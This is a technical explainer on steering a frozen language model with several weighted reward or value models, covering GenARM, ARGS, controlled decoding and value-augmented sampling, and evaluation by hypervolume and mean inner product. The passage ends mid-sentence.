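# Combining Per-Objective Reward and Value Models to Steer a Frozen Language Model

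## Steering a frozen language model by several weighted objectives

Reward-guided decoding changes what a language model writes without changing the model. Before each new word, small scoring models rate the candidates for qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and a program adds those ratings to the language model's log-probabilities before picking one. When users want several qualities but disagree about how much each should count, each quality can have its own scoring model, and each user can have a weight for each quality. New weights take effect from the next word, with no further training. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, places the technique among those that use rewards at inference, while the model generates text.

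The older approach trains the language model itself, once for every setting of the objective weights. The amount of training grows with the number of settings, which Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, expect to be much larger than the number of objectives. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, tested their system on three objectives at 36 settings, for which the older approach would have needed 36 trained models. Most published evidence on steering a frozen model comes from small open models, chiefly Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-7B, which have about seven billion parameters each. The results may not carry over to the far larger systems of 2026.

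### Next-token probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the part of the response that already exists, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y_1 to y_T, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

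p0(y | x) = p0(y_1 | x) × p0(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p0(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_T−1)

Here p0 is the frozen base model, which generates the text and whose parameters never change. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why steering methods work with log-probabilities. Adding 0.7 to one token's log-probability, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, roughly doubles that token's odds.

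### Rewards from preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a number, r(x, y), that estimates how well the response meets some objective. Most training data for reward models are preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. With several objectives, each pair needs a label for each objective. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset that Lin and colleagues use, has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the more helpful response in a pair can be the more harmful one. Wu describes a growing practice of having a strong language model judge the pairs instead of people, which costs less but may lower the quality of the labels.

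To get from labels to numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a rater prefers y_a to y_b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_a beats y_b | x) = exp(r(x, y_a)) / (exp(r(x, y_a)) + exp(r(x, y_b))) = σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b))

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair it lowers the loss

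−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

which is 0.31 when the model puts the better response ahead by 1, and 1.31 when it puts the better response behind by 1.

Only differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt matter, so a reward's zero point is arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. The scale of a reward does matter when several are combined. If one reward model's scores range from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, equal weights will in practice favour the first.

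### The objective and its solution

Suppose there are k objectives, with rewards r_1 to r_k. A user's preference weights w_1 to w_k are non-negative numbers, usually summing to 1, that say how much each objective counts. The aim is a distribution p over responses that earns a high weighted reward and stays close to the base model:

maximise over p: E_p[w_1 r_1(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)] − beta × KL(p || p0)

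E_p means the average over responses drawn from p. The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from p0. It is the average of log p(y | x) − log p0(y | x) over responses drawn from p, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Beta sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model, so a smaller beta means stronger guidance.

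A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues warn that without the penalty, a model can drift away from such text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) kept their comparisons to KL values below 10, saying that steered models show significant signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point.

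The objective has an exact solution, which this text will call p_w:

p_w(y | x) = p0(y | x) × exp((w_1 r_1(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)) / beta) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives beta × log Z(x) − beta × KL(p || p_w). Since a KL divergence is never negative, p = p_w maximizes the objective.

For example, suppose the base model gives only two responses, a blunt one with probability 0.8 and a careful one with probability 0.2. The blunt response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the careful one scores 1 and 3. With weights of 0.5 each, their weighted rewards are 1 and 2. At beta = 1, the formula multiplies 0.8 by e and 0.2 by e², then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the careful response probability 0.40. Halving beta raises that probability to 0.65. If beta stays at 1 and all the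 weight goes to helpfulness, it falls to 0.08.

Only the ratios w_i / beta matter, so doubling every weight along with beta changes nothing. This makes published weights hard to compare. In one experiment, *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) raised the ratio for helpfulness from 0 to 1 while lowering the ratio for harmlessness from 5 to 0. An "equal" setting on that scale need not match an equal setting in another paper.

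Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object to the weighted sum because it assumes that conflicting objectives can be reduced to a single signal. They replace it with a game between the objectives. Most work keeps the sum, which has the advantage of the closed form above.

### Why the solution does not give the next token

The formula for p_w ranks finished responses, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which are too numerous to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10 to the power 450 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Training the language model by reinforcement learning avoids the sum but changes the model. A frozen model has to generate responses from p_w one token at a time, which requires a score for each possible next token.

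The rewards do not score unfinished responses. Mudgal and colleagues define the reward as zero for every token except the one that ends the response, which receives the whole reward. A response that begins "The best way to deal with him is to" may go on to recommend patience or cruelty, so a reward model built for finished responses cannot yet give it a definite score.

The exact score for each candidate next token follows from p_w. It depends on the average of exp(weighted reward / beta) over all the ways the base model could complete the response after that token, weighted by their probability. Multiplying the token's base probability by this average and rescaling over the vocabulary gives the exact next-token probability under p_w. Beta times the logarithm of the average is called the soft value. Computing it by brute force would mean generating many full responses for every candidate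 at every step.

Xu and colleagues compared two obvious shortcuts with a model fine-tuned directly on preference pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). The first, ARGS, gives the unfinished response to an ordinary reward model as if it were complete. With GPT-4 as judge on 300 prompts, ARGS lost to the DPO model 71% of the time and won 24%. The second, Transfer-Q, extends each of ten candidate tokens before scoring it. It lost 64% of the time and took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS. It added only 20 tokens to each candidate, so the reward model was still scoring incomplete responses. These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method and from a seven-billion-parameter base model, but the speed gap follows directly from the number of continuations Transfer-Q has to generate.

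Two kinds of learned score avoid the dilemma. An autoregressive reward model is built like a language model, and its reward for a response is the sum of its next-token log-probabilities, so each token has its own share of the total. Xu and colleagues train one for each objective. A prefix value function estimates the expected reward of an unfinished response once it is complete. Mudgal and colleagues train these on completions sampled from the base model. At each step, the program adds the weighted scores, divided by beta, to the base model's log-probabilities. Neither score generally equals the soft value, so the generated text follows p_w only approximately.

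### Measuring a set of trade-offs

Steering by weights produces one result for each weight setting, and a fair test has to judge these results together. For each weight vector w, testers generate responses to a fixed set of prompts, score them with a reward model for each objective, and average each objective's scores. This gives a point R(w) with one coordinate per objective. Lin and colleagues used two objectives and 11 weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

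One point dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, the definition *ProSocialAlign* (2025) uses for rewards. The Pareto front is the set of points that no other point dominates, so improving one objective from there means worsening another. Lee and colleagues explain why a weighted sum is a sensible target. If all the weights are positive, a result with the highest possible weighted sum must lie on the front, because any result that dominated it would have a higher sum. This argument fails if a weight is zero, because the ignored objective might be improved without lowering the others. With the KL penalty, the solution p_w is guaranteed to be undominated only among distributions at least as close to p0, and a smaller beta can still raise every reward at once.

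Hypervolume (HV) condenses a set of points into one number. Testers choose a reference point z that is worse than every result on every objective, and measure the region between z and the results:

HV_z(S) = volume of all points v such that z ≤ v ≤ q on every objective, for some result q in S

*Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) describes HV as the volume covered by a set of boxes, each with z at its lower corner and a result at its upper corner. Lin and colleagues write the formula for losses, with the inequalities reversed. According to *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from preference data, HV is the most widely used measure in multi-objective reinforcement learning because a set of results that dominates another always scores higher.

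HV ignores which weights produced which point. Mean inner product (MIP) looks at exactly that. For N weight settings,

MIP = (1/N) × the sum over settings of w_1 R_1(w) + … + w_k R_k(w)

The rationale, as *Panacea* (2024) puts it for a single setting, is that a reward ought to be large where its weight is large. Consider two imaginary systems, tested at three settings, with results in the order (helpfulness, harmlessness):

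| Weights | System A | Inner product | System B | Inner product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 4 | (1, 4) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 4) | 4 | (4, 1) | 1 |

Both systems reach the same three points, so with the reference point at (0, 0) both have an HV of 11. This is the total area of three vertical strips, with a width of 1 at height 4, a width of 2 at height 3, and a width of 1 at height 1. A further result at (2, 2) would not increase the HV, because (3, 3) dominates it. The systems do differ in MIP, where System A scores 3.67 and System B scores 1.67, since B becomes more harmless as the user asks for more help. HV depends heavily on the reference point, as *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns; moving it to (−1, −1) here raises the HV from 11 to 20.

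The two measures can also rank real systems differently. Lin and colleagues steered a frozen Alpaca-7B with separately trained autoregressive reward models and compared this with policy mixing, which combines the next-token probabilities of separately fine-tuned models. The reward models had a better HV (99.3 against 90.0) and a much worse MIP (0.80 against 2.15). They reached better trade-offs overall but matched the requested weights less closely.

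### The order of the work

To steer a model this way, a developer first trains either one scoring model per objective or a single model that takes the weights as input. The developer then chooses a rule for combining the scores with the base model's log-probabilities at every token, checks how far the resulting choices deviate from p_w, and decides whether the error is worth correcting. The next step is to compare the method with mixing or merging separately aligned models, using at least HV and MIP. Setting the weights comes last and can be difficult, because few users know whether they want a harmlessness weight of 0.6 or 0.7.

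## Training one autoregressive reward model for each objective

Xu and colleagues' GenARM steers with autoregressive reward models, each of which scores every possible next token in one forward pass. A developer trains one for each objective, using the same preference pairs as for an ordinary reward model. Training uses neither the frozen base model nor the preference weights.

### The reward and the loss

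Developers usually make an ordinary reward model from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number for the whole text. Xu and colleagues keep the kind of final layer that language models have, which outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If q_i is the resulting distribution for objective i, the reward for a response is the log-probability that q_i gives it:

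r_i(x, y) = log q_i(y_1 | x) + log q_i(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log q_i(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_T−1)

Each term is one token's score, the natural log of the probability the model gives that token. If the harmlessness model gives "kind" a probability of 0.5 as the next token and "cruel" a probability of 0.01, their scores are −0.7 and −4.6. Scores can't be above zero, but this doesn't matter because only differences between rewards count.

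The loss is the usual one for preference pairs, with one extra constant, beta_r:

−log σ(beta_r × (log q_i(y_better | x) − log q_i(y_worse | x)))

The labels apply to whole responses and don't mark the words that made one response better, so the model has to learn this from many pairs. Training raises the probability of tokens that appear mostly in preferred responses and lowers the probability of tokens that appear mostly in rejected ones. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model trained on harmlessness labels gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

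That is only one example, and Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that the reward often goes to the wrong tokens. A model trained to give preferred responses a higher total score can do so by raising the scores of neutral words such as "and" or "the", which weakens the signal from the few words that mattered. They instead run the frozen model on each response under two instructions, one to be helpful, accurate and polite and one to leave out critical information. Only tokens whose log-probability differs a lot between the two runs get a reward, positive in preferred responses and negative in rejected ones. They then train a small model on these rewards and report that this beats earlier steering methods and DPO.

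### The meaning of beta_r

The constant beta_r sets how large a gap in log-probability corresponds to a given strength of preference. If raters prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the loss is lowest when beta_r times the gap equals 1.1, since σ(1.1) is 0.75. The gap is 2.2 if beta_r is 0.5, 22 if it is 0.05, and 110 if it is 0.01. A smaller beta_r therefore drives the two log-probabilities further apart, and the resulting scores steer the base model more strongly.

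Beta applies only when the program generates text. The reward is beta_r × log q_i on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a difference of 1.1 means a 75% preference. The program adds log q_i / beta to the base model's log-probabilities, which is equivalent to using the Bradley-Terry reward with a penalty of beta × beta_r. Xu and colleagues' main experiment set beta_r to 0.05 and beta to 1, for a nominal penalty of 0.05, while the DPO model they compared it with had a penalty of 0.1. These figures assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and a model that passes over its data once may stop well short of a gap of 110.

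### The difference from DPO

Direct preference optimization trains the text-generating model itself, with a loss that compares its probabilities to those of the base model:

−log σ(beta × (log(p(y_better | x) / p0(y_better | x)) − log(p(y_worse | x) / p0(y_worse | x))))

Removing the two p0 terms from the DPO loss gives GenARM's loss. A DPO model combines the learned reward with one base model, so a developer who switches to another base must train a new model. An autoregressive reward model can guide any base model with the same vocabulary, including one ten times its size, and several of them can guide the same base model.

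Dropping p0 has a drawback. Xu and colleagues start the reward model from an ordinary language model, so before reward training its "reward" only measures how predictable a text is. If beta is 1 and the reward model is still a copy of the base model, adding its scores to the base model's log-probabilities squares every next-token probability before rescaling. This makes the text more predictable but no closer to anyone's preferences. Some of this effect may survive training.

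Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to token rewards derived from DPO models in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. A token can have a high probability without deserving a high reward, for example in a confident wrong answer. In one grade-school mathematics problem, the DPO-derived rewards were high for line breaks but not for the dollar amounts that decided whether the answer was right. Their objection to treating generation probabilities as rewards also applies to GenARM. They also attribute outlying rewards to dividing by a reference model, which GenARM does not do.

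### Which rewards a log-probability can express

Requiring a reward to be a log-probability looks restrictive, because the exponentials of the rewards must then sum to 1 over all responses. Xu and colleagues prove that it excludes nothing that matters. Take any reward r(x, y) and define

q(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (sum over all responses z of exp(r(x, z)))

This is a probability distribution, provided the sum is finite, as it is when responses have a maximum length. Taking logarithms gives

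log q(y | x) = r(x, y) − log(sum over all responses z of exp(r(x, z)))

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt. As described earlier, Rafailov and colleagues showed that subtracting such a term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so log q can replace r.

In the example of the blunt and careful responses, the helpfulness rewards were 2 and 1. The formula gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, whose logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31. Each logarithm is 2.31 lower than the original reward, so the difference between the two responses is still 1.

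The replacement is also unique. If two distributions q and q′ gave equivalent rewards, then q′(y | x) would equal q(y | x) × exp(f(x)) for some function f of the prompt. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)), so f(x) is zero and the distributions are the same. Both results hold for beta_r × log q with any positive beta_r. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the parametrisation and the expressiveness result to models that answer questions about images.

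The theorem shows that, for whole responses and any given reward, some q makes p0(y | x) × q(y | x)^(1/beta), once normalized, equal to the optimal distribution. GenARM samples from that distribution only approximately, because it adds q's scores one token at a time. The exact next-token rule averages exp(reward / beta) over completions sampled from the base model. The next-token probabilities of q come from a sum over all possible completions, which gives completions the same weight whether or not the base model is likely to write them.

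A two-token response at beta = 1 shows the difference. After first token A, the response ends with a reward of either 0 or 2, and the base model gives the ending with reward 0 a probability of 99%. After first token B, both possible endings have a reward of 1. The exponentials of the rewards sum to 8.4 after A and 5.4 after B, so a perfectly trained q favours A by about 1.5 to 1. Their averages, weighted by the base model's probabilities, are 1.06 after A and 2.72 after B, so the exact rule favours B by about 2.6 to 1. GenARM steers towards A, and 93% of its responses that start with A then end with a reward of 0.

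### Token scores as advantages

In reinforcement learning, the value V of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, and Q is the total it can expect if it first takes a particular action. The difference Q − V is the action's advantage. For text, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for varied behaviour as well as for success. Chen and colleagues show that in this setting, a token's advantage equals a constant times the log-probability that the best policy gives it. Xu and colleagues also interpret an autoregressive reward model's scores as advantages, so a token's score reflects its effect on the rest of the response as well as its own merit.

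They base this on the regret model of preference, in which raters judge a response by how far its choices fall short of the best available ones. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) formalizes this by defining negative regret as the discounted sum of the advantages along the trajectory. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) replaced the advantage with a policy's log-probability, and GenARM relies on this step. Reward learning more often assumes that raters judge by total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that if people judge by regret, models trained on the total-reward assumption learn an approximate advantage.

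The two assumptions give the same comparison between complete responses to the same prompt, as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones. The advantage of each token is its reward plus the value after it minus the value before it. When the advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value at the prompt. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so the prompt's value does not affect the comparison.

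The advantage assumes that the best maximum-entropy policy will finish the response, which is doubtful because the frozen base model will actually finish it under guidance. In the two-token example, A has the higher advantage because the best policy would often continue to the ending worth 2, which the base model almost never writes.

### Scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model instead of an autoregressive one. It takes the base model's k most likely next tokens, appends each to the text so far, and runs the reward model on each extended text. A token's total is the base model's score for it plus w times the reward. The program can pick the token with the highest total or sample so that tokens with higher totals are more likely. With LLaMA-7B as the base model, k = 10 and w = 1.5 worked best on the validation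 data. The average reward was 19.6% higher than when the program always picked the base model's most likely token, but this was measured with the same reward model used for steering. The reward began to fall when w grew too large.

However, training compares only finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way may give unfinished text any score. A response's reward is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and preferences between finished responses constrain only these sums, so many different sets of contributions fit the data equally well. For example, every token except the last could contribute zero. Such a model could rank finished responses perfectly, but it would not guide the base model until the final token.

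The proof shows what can happen, but a real network might still generalise sensibly to unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole summaries and on 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut ones, which is no better than guessing. Each figure comes from about ten pairs, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the proof.

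An autoregressive reward model cannot put all of its reward on the last token, because every earlier token would then need a score of zero. A score of zero means a probability of 1, and no distribution can give that to every candidate. Because q is unique, the rewards of all finished responses together determine the score of every token. But a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the scores of unfamiliar text still depend on how the network generalises.

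Rashid and colleagues' own remedy was to train an ordinary reward model on partial responses, giving each one the label of the full response it came from. In their tests, this raised the average reward for summaries to 2.36, from 1.57 with ARGS. On dialogue, the gain over ARGS was too small to distinguish from chance.

The remedy has its own flaw, which *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves with a small example. Suppose the best possible response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two poor ones. The best response and the two poor ones share an opening, while the mediocre one begins differently. The shared opening then wins one comparison out of three, so the trained model scores it below the mediocre response's opening. The score depends on how often the dataset continues an opening badly, as well as on how good a response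 the opening can lead to.

Their new method scores an opening by its best possible completion instead. It trains the model so that the score of a text equals the highest score among its one-token extensions, and it outputs scores for the whole vocabulary at once, as GenARM does. On summaries it reached an average reward of 2.05, against 1.46 for ARGS and 1.56 for the model trained on openings, with standard errors between 0.15 and 0.19. Best-completion scoring is also inexact, because it matches the soft value only as beta approaches zero. At any larger beta, it scores an opening too highly if the base model would hardly ever write that opening's one excellent completion.

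### Results against DPO and earlier steering methods

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on a single objective using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which one label per pair of responses covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their base model was a LLaMA-7B that Khanov and colleagues had fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO model from this base, each for one pass over the data. The test was the one described earlier, in which ARGS and Transfer-Q lost to the DPO model. GPT-4 judged answers of at most 128 tokens to 300 prompts. The test also included CARDS, which generates text in short segments and selects them with an ordinary reward model.

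| GenARM against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus half of ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 69.2% |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 57.3% |

With 300 prompts, two equally good methods would score between about 44% and 56% against each other 95% of the time. The result against DPO is therefore a draw, and the lead over CARDS is narrow. The leads over ARGS and Transfer-Q are far too large to be chance. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lead over ARGS, because the comparison used the settings its developers had chosen for this base model and dataset.

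Xu and colleagues left mathematics and coding to future work. *TARo* (2026) trains a GenARM-style reward model for reasoning and adds a small router that determines how to combine the reward model's scores with the base model's at each token.

### A small reward model guiding a larger one

Weak-to-strong guidance avoids training the large model. Xu and colleagues tested it on Tulu2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size has a version fine-tuned only on example answers and another trained further with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The researchers trained one 7B autoregressive reward model on UltraFeedback and used it to guide the version without DPO at each size. They then compared the models' answers with those of the unguided 7B model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers.

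The guided 7B model did better than the 7B DPO model, and the guided 13B model nearly matched the 13B DPO model. At 70B, guidance closed more than 70% of the gap between the unguided model and the DPO model. This held for both the raw win rate and the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Both 70B models were compressed to lower numerical precision because the researchers lacked the computing power for the full versions.

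ARGS did poorly on these longer answers. It produced gibberish at its usual w of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered w to 0.4, the largest value that avoided this. They also compared GenARM with best-of-16, in which the base model writes 16 complete answers and an ordinary 7B reward model picks one. GenARM beat best-of-16 at every size when their answers were compared directly.

When GPT-4's answers were the reference instead, GenARM recovered over 60% of the 70B gap in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate. Best-of-16 beat both GenARM and the 70B DPO model on length-controlled win rate, but GenARM beat best-of-16 on raw win rate. Xu and colleagues attribute best-of-16's length-controlled result to the length correction, because its answers were much shorter than GPT-4's. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the ranking depends on which model provides the reference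 answers, so GenARM may not do better for a developer who can generate 16 answers per prompt.

Shen and colleagues predict that this kind of guidance has a ceiling, because a large model that follows a small reward model ends up imitating it and loses its advantage in ability. The formula supports this prediction when beta is very small, since q_i then outweighs p0. In the Tulu2 results, the 7B model improved the 70B model considerably, so no such collapse occurred. But guidance fell further behind DPO as the base model grew, which a milder ceiling would also produce.

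### Training cost and settings for two objectives

Training an autoregressive reward model takes about as long as training an ordinary one. Starting from the same 7B model and making one pass over a filtered version of HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues trained the autoregressive model in 12,162 seconds and the ordinary one in 11,722, a difference of 4%. Both runs used LoRA, which freezes a network's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The autoregressive model's vocabulary-sized final layer adds about 131 million parameters to the other 6.6 billion. Each new objective requires another full training run, and avoiding this is one motive for the single weight-conditioned model of Lin and colleagues.

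For their two-objective experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model from Alpaca-7B. They trained each for one epoch on its own labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, using LoRA and the same learning rate. They set beta_r to 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Under the training loss, a 75% preference for one response over another therefore corresponds to a log-probability gap of 2.2 in the helpfulness model and 110 in the harmlessness model. Training may not reach the larger gap, but the two models' scores are still not on the same scale.

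In one example from Xu and colleagues, the prompt asked how to post tweets that look as if they come from the president. A DPO model trained only for helpfulness explained how, and one trained only for harmlessness only refused. With equal coefficients, GenARM advised against impersonation, warned of legal trouble, and suggested a parody account.

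## Training one prefix value function for each objective

A prefix value function is trained from an existing reward for finished responses, usually on text generated by the base model. GenARM's reward models are trained on preference pairs, without reference to what the base model would write.

### What the function predicts

For objective i, the base-policy value of a prefix y_1 … y_t is

V_i(x, y_1 … y_t) = the average of r_i(x, y) over all completions, weighted by their probability under p0

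In the earlier two-token example, the base model follows A with the ending worth 2 only 1% of the time, so the value is 0.02 after A, and it is 1 after B. The value of a finished response is its reward.

Mudgal and colleagues show that these values give an exact solution when a program changes the probabilities of only the next token and the base model writes the rest. The distribution that best trades off expected reward against the KL penalty on that token is then p0(token) × exp(V_i / beta), rescaled to sum to 1. In practice the program steers every later token too, so this assumption doesn't hold. They note that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses.

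### CD-FUDGE: regression on the final reward

Controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' framework, has two ways to fit the values. CD-FUDGE adapts an older method, FUDGE. The developer samples responses from the base model, scores each finished one, and trains a scoring model to predict that score from every prefix. The loss for one response is

½ × sum over t of (V_i(x, y_1 … y_t) − r_i(x, y))²

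The training target for a prefix is the reward of the one response that followed it. Among 100 sampled responses that begin with A, about 99 have a target of 0 and one has a target of 2. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, 0.02, which is the correct value for A. Mudgal and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that training on these single outcomes converges to a stationary point of the loss measured against the true values. This guarantee requires text sampled from the base model. If the responses came from another source, the value function would learn the expected reward of that source's responses.

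### CD-Q: learning from the next token's values

CD-Q replaces the observed reward with a target computed from the scoring model's own predictions one token later:

v_t = sum over tokens z of p0(z | x, y_1 … y_t) × V_i(x, y_1 … y_t, z), if the response is unfinished

v_t = r_i(x, y), if y_t ends the response

The loss is ½ × the sum over t of (V_i(x, y_1 … y_t) − v_t)², and training treats v_t as a constant. The model first learns the rewards of finished responses, then the values of prefixes one token from the end, and so on backwards. Once the model has learned the rewards of the two endings after A, the formula gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 directly.

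The training responses can come from any source, provided the reward model has scored them. But training needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every position and a value for every token in the vocabulary, so Mudgal and colleagues' scoring model outputs all these values in one pass.

Reinforcement learning has a known risk of instability when training combines a neural network, targets taken from the network's own output, and data from a different policy. CD-Q can combine all three. Mudgal and colleagues say that a simple modification provably converges.

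In their tests, CD-Q was steadier than CD-FUDGE. When the reward was response length, its predictions for finished responses were much less noisy. But on 1,500 pairs of responses judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, both scoring models picked the preferred response 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their targets. A perfect value function would match the reward model here, because the value of a finished response is its reward. When used token by token, neither method improved helpfulness and harmlessness much over the fine-tuned baselines.

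### Value Augmented Sampling

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, blend the two kinds of target. They sample responses from the frozen model only, score them, and train with an algorithm called TD(λ), whose target for a prefix of t tokens in a response of T tokens is

(1 − λ) × [V_i after t+1 tokens + λ × V_i after t+2 tokens + λ² × V_i after t+3 tokens + …] + λ^(T−t−1) × r_i(x, y)

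The bracketed terms stop one token before the end. Setting λ to 1 leaves only the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE, and setting it to 0 leaves only the next prefix's value. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.95, which gives the observed reward a weight of 38% for a prefix 20 tokens from the end and 0.6% for one 100 tokens from the end. The remaining weight is on the model's own predictions.

They also checked the accuracy of the value estimates directly by sampling ten completions for each of a set of half-finished responses and averaging the rewards. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the squared error of the estimates against these averages fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the reward of the steered text rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

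To handle several objectives, Han and colleagues use the fact that a base-policy value is an average. The weighted sum of the objectives' base-policy values therefore equals the base-policy value of the weighted reward, so a developer can train one value function per objective and choose the weights later. This does not make the combined guidance optimal, because optimal guidance needs soft values, which do not add in this way.

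### Aggregate value matching

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object to regressing every prefix on one observed reward. A prefix's value should be the average over its possible continuations, but the regression gives every prefix of a response the same target, whichever tokens helped or harmed it. In their diagnostic tests, models trained this way gave nearly uniform values after the first few positions, which leaves little to steer by. Their aggregate value-matching loss compares only the average of the predicted values with the reward:

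((1/T) × sum over t of V_i(x, y_1 … y_t) − r_i(x, y))²

The objection is strongest when data are scarce. Regression on single outcomes recovers the mean when the base model wrote the text and similar prefixes recur often enough. Hu and colleagues trained on existing datasets instead of text sampled from the base model, to save the compute that sampling requires.

Their own loss does not define a value function, which is a serious theoretical gap. For the response that follows A with the ending worth 2, the true values are 0.02 and 2. Their average is 1.01 rather than 2, so the true values would incur a loss. A model that gave every unfinished prefix 0 and every finished response T times its reward would have zero loss, but it could not guide generation before the last token. Rashid and colleagues found the same freedom in ordinary reward models, and only the network's tendency to generalise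 smoothly limits it.

The aggregate loss still worked better in practice than per-prefix regression. On 100 harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B's average score was −6.5 without steering, 13.0 with per-prefix regression and 16.3 with the aggregate loss, as scored by a separate reward model. On 100 general instructions, the scores were 1.8, 3.1 and 5.5. The ranking was the same for Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison fixed the guidance strength at 1. At the same strength, values that vary more between prefixes steer the model more, so part of the gain may come from stronger steering.

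### Rare good completions

A base-policy value is low whenever the base model seldom writes the good completions, even if a guided model would often write them. In the two-token example, the base-policy value after A is only 0.02, because the base model gives the ending worth 2 a probability of 1%. The program uses the actual rewards at the last token, so with a small beta it usually reaches that ending after A. At beta = 0.2, it multiplies the ending's 1% probability by exp(2/0.2), or about 22,000, before normalizing, and 99.6% of guided responses that start with A end with a reward of 2.

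The soft value accounts for this. When beta is large, it is close to the base-policy value plus the variance of the reward divided by 2 × beta, so the two values are close under weak guidance and differ more as guidance strengthens or the rewards vary more. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, makes the problem worse. Han and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would cut the probability of an ending from 1% to 0.14%.

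Han and colleagues present base-policy values as the solution to the whole-response problem, but their derivation treats the choice at each step separately. It ignores how each choice affects which prefixes come later, and the example shows that this effect matters. Zhou and colleagues instead learn the whole distribution of rewards from the base model's completions and derive the soft value from it. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAVIS* that the highest rewards are by definition rare in such samples, so learning that end of the distribution can take massive amounts of data.

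### Refitting on guided text

MAVIS keeps one value model per objective and retrains it on text from an increasingly well-guided model. For each objective the procedure is:

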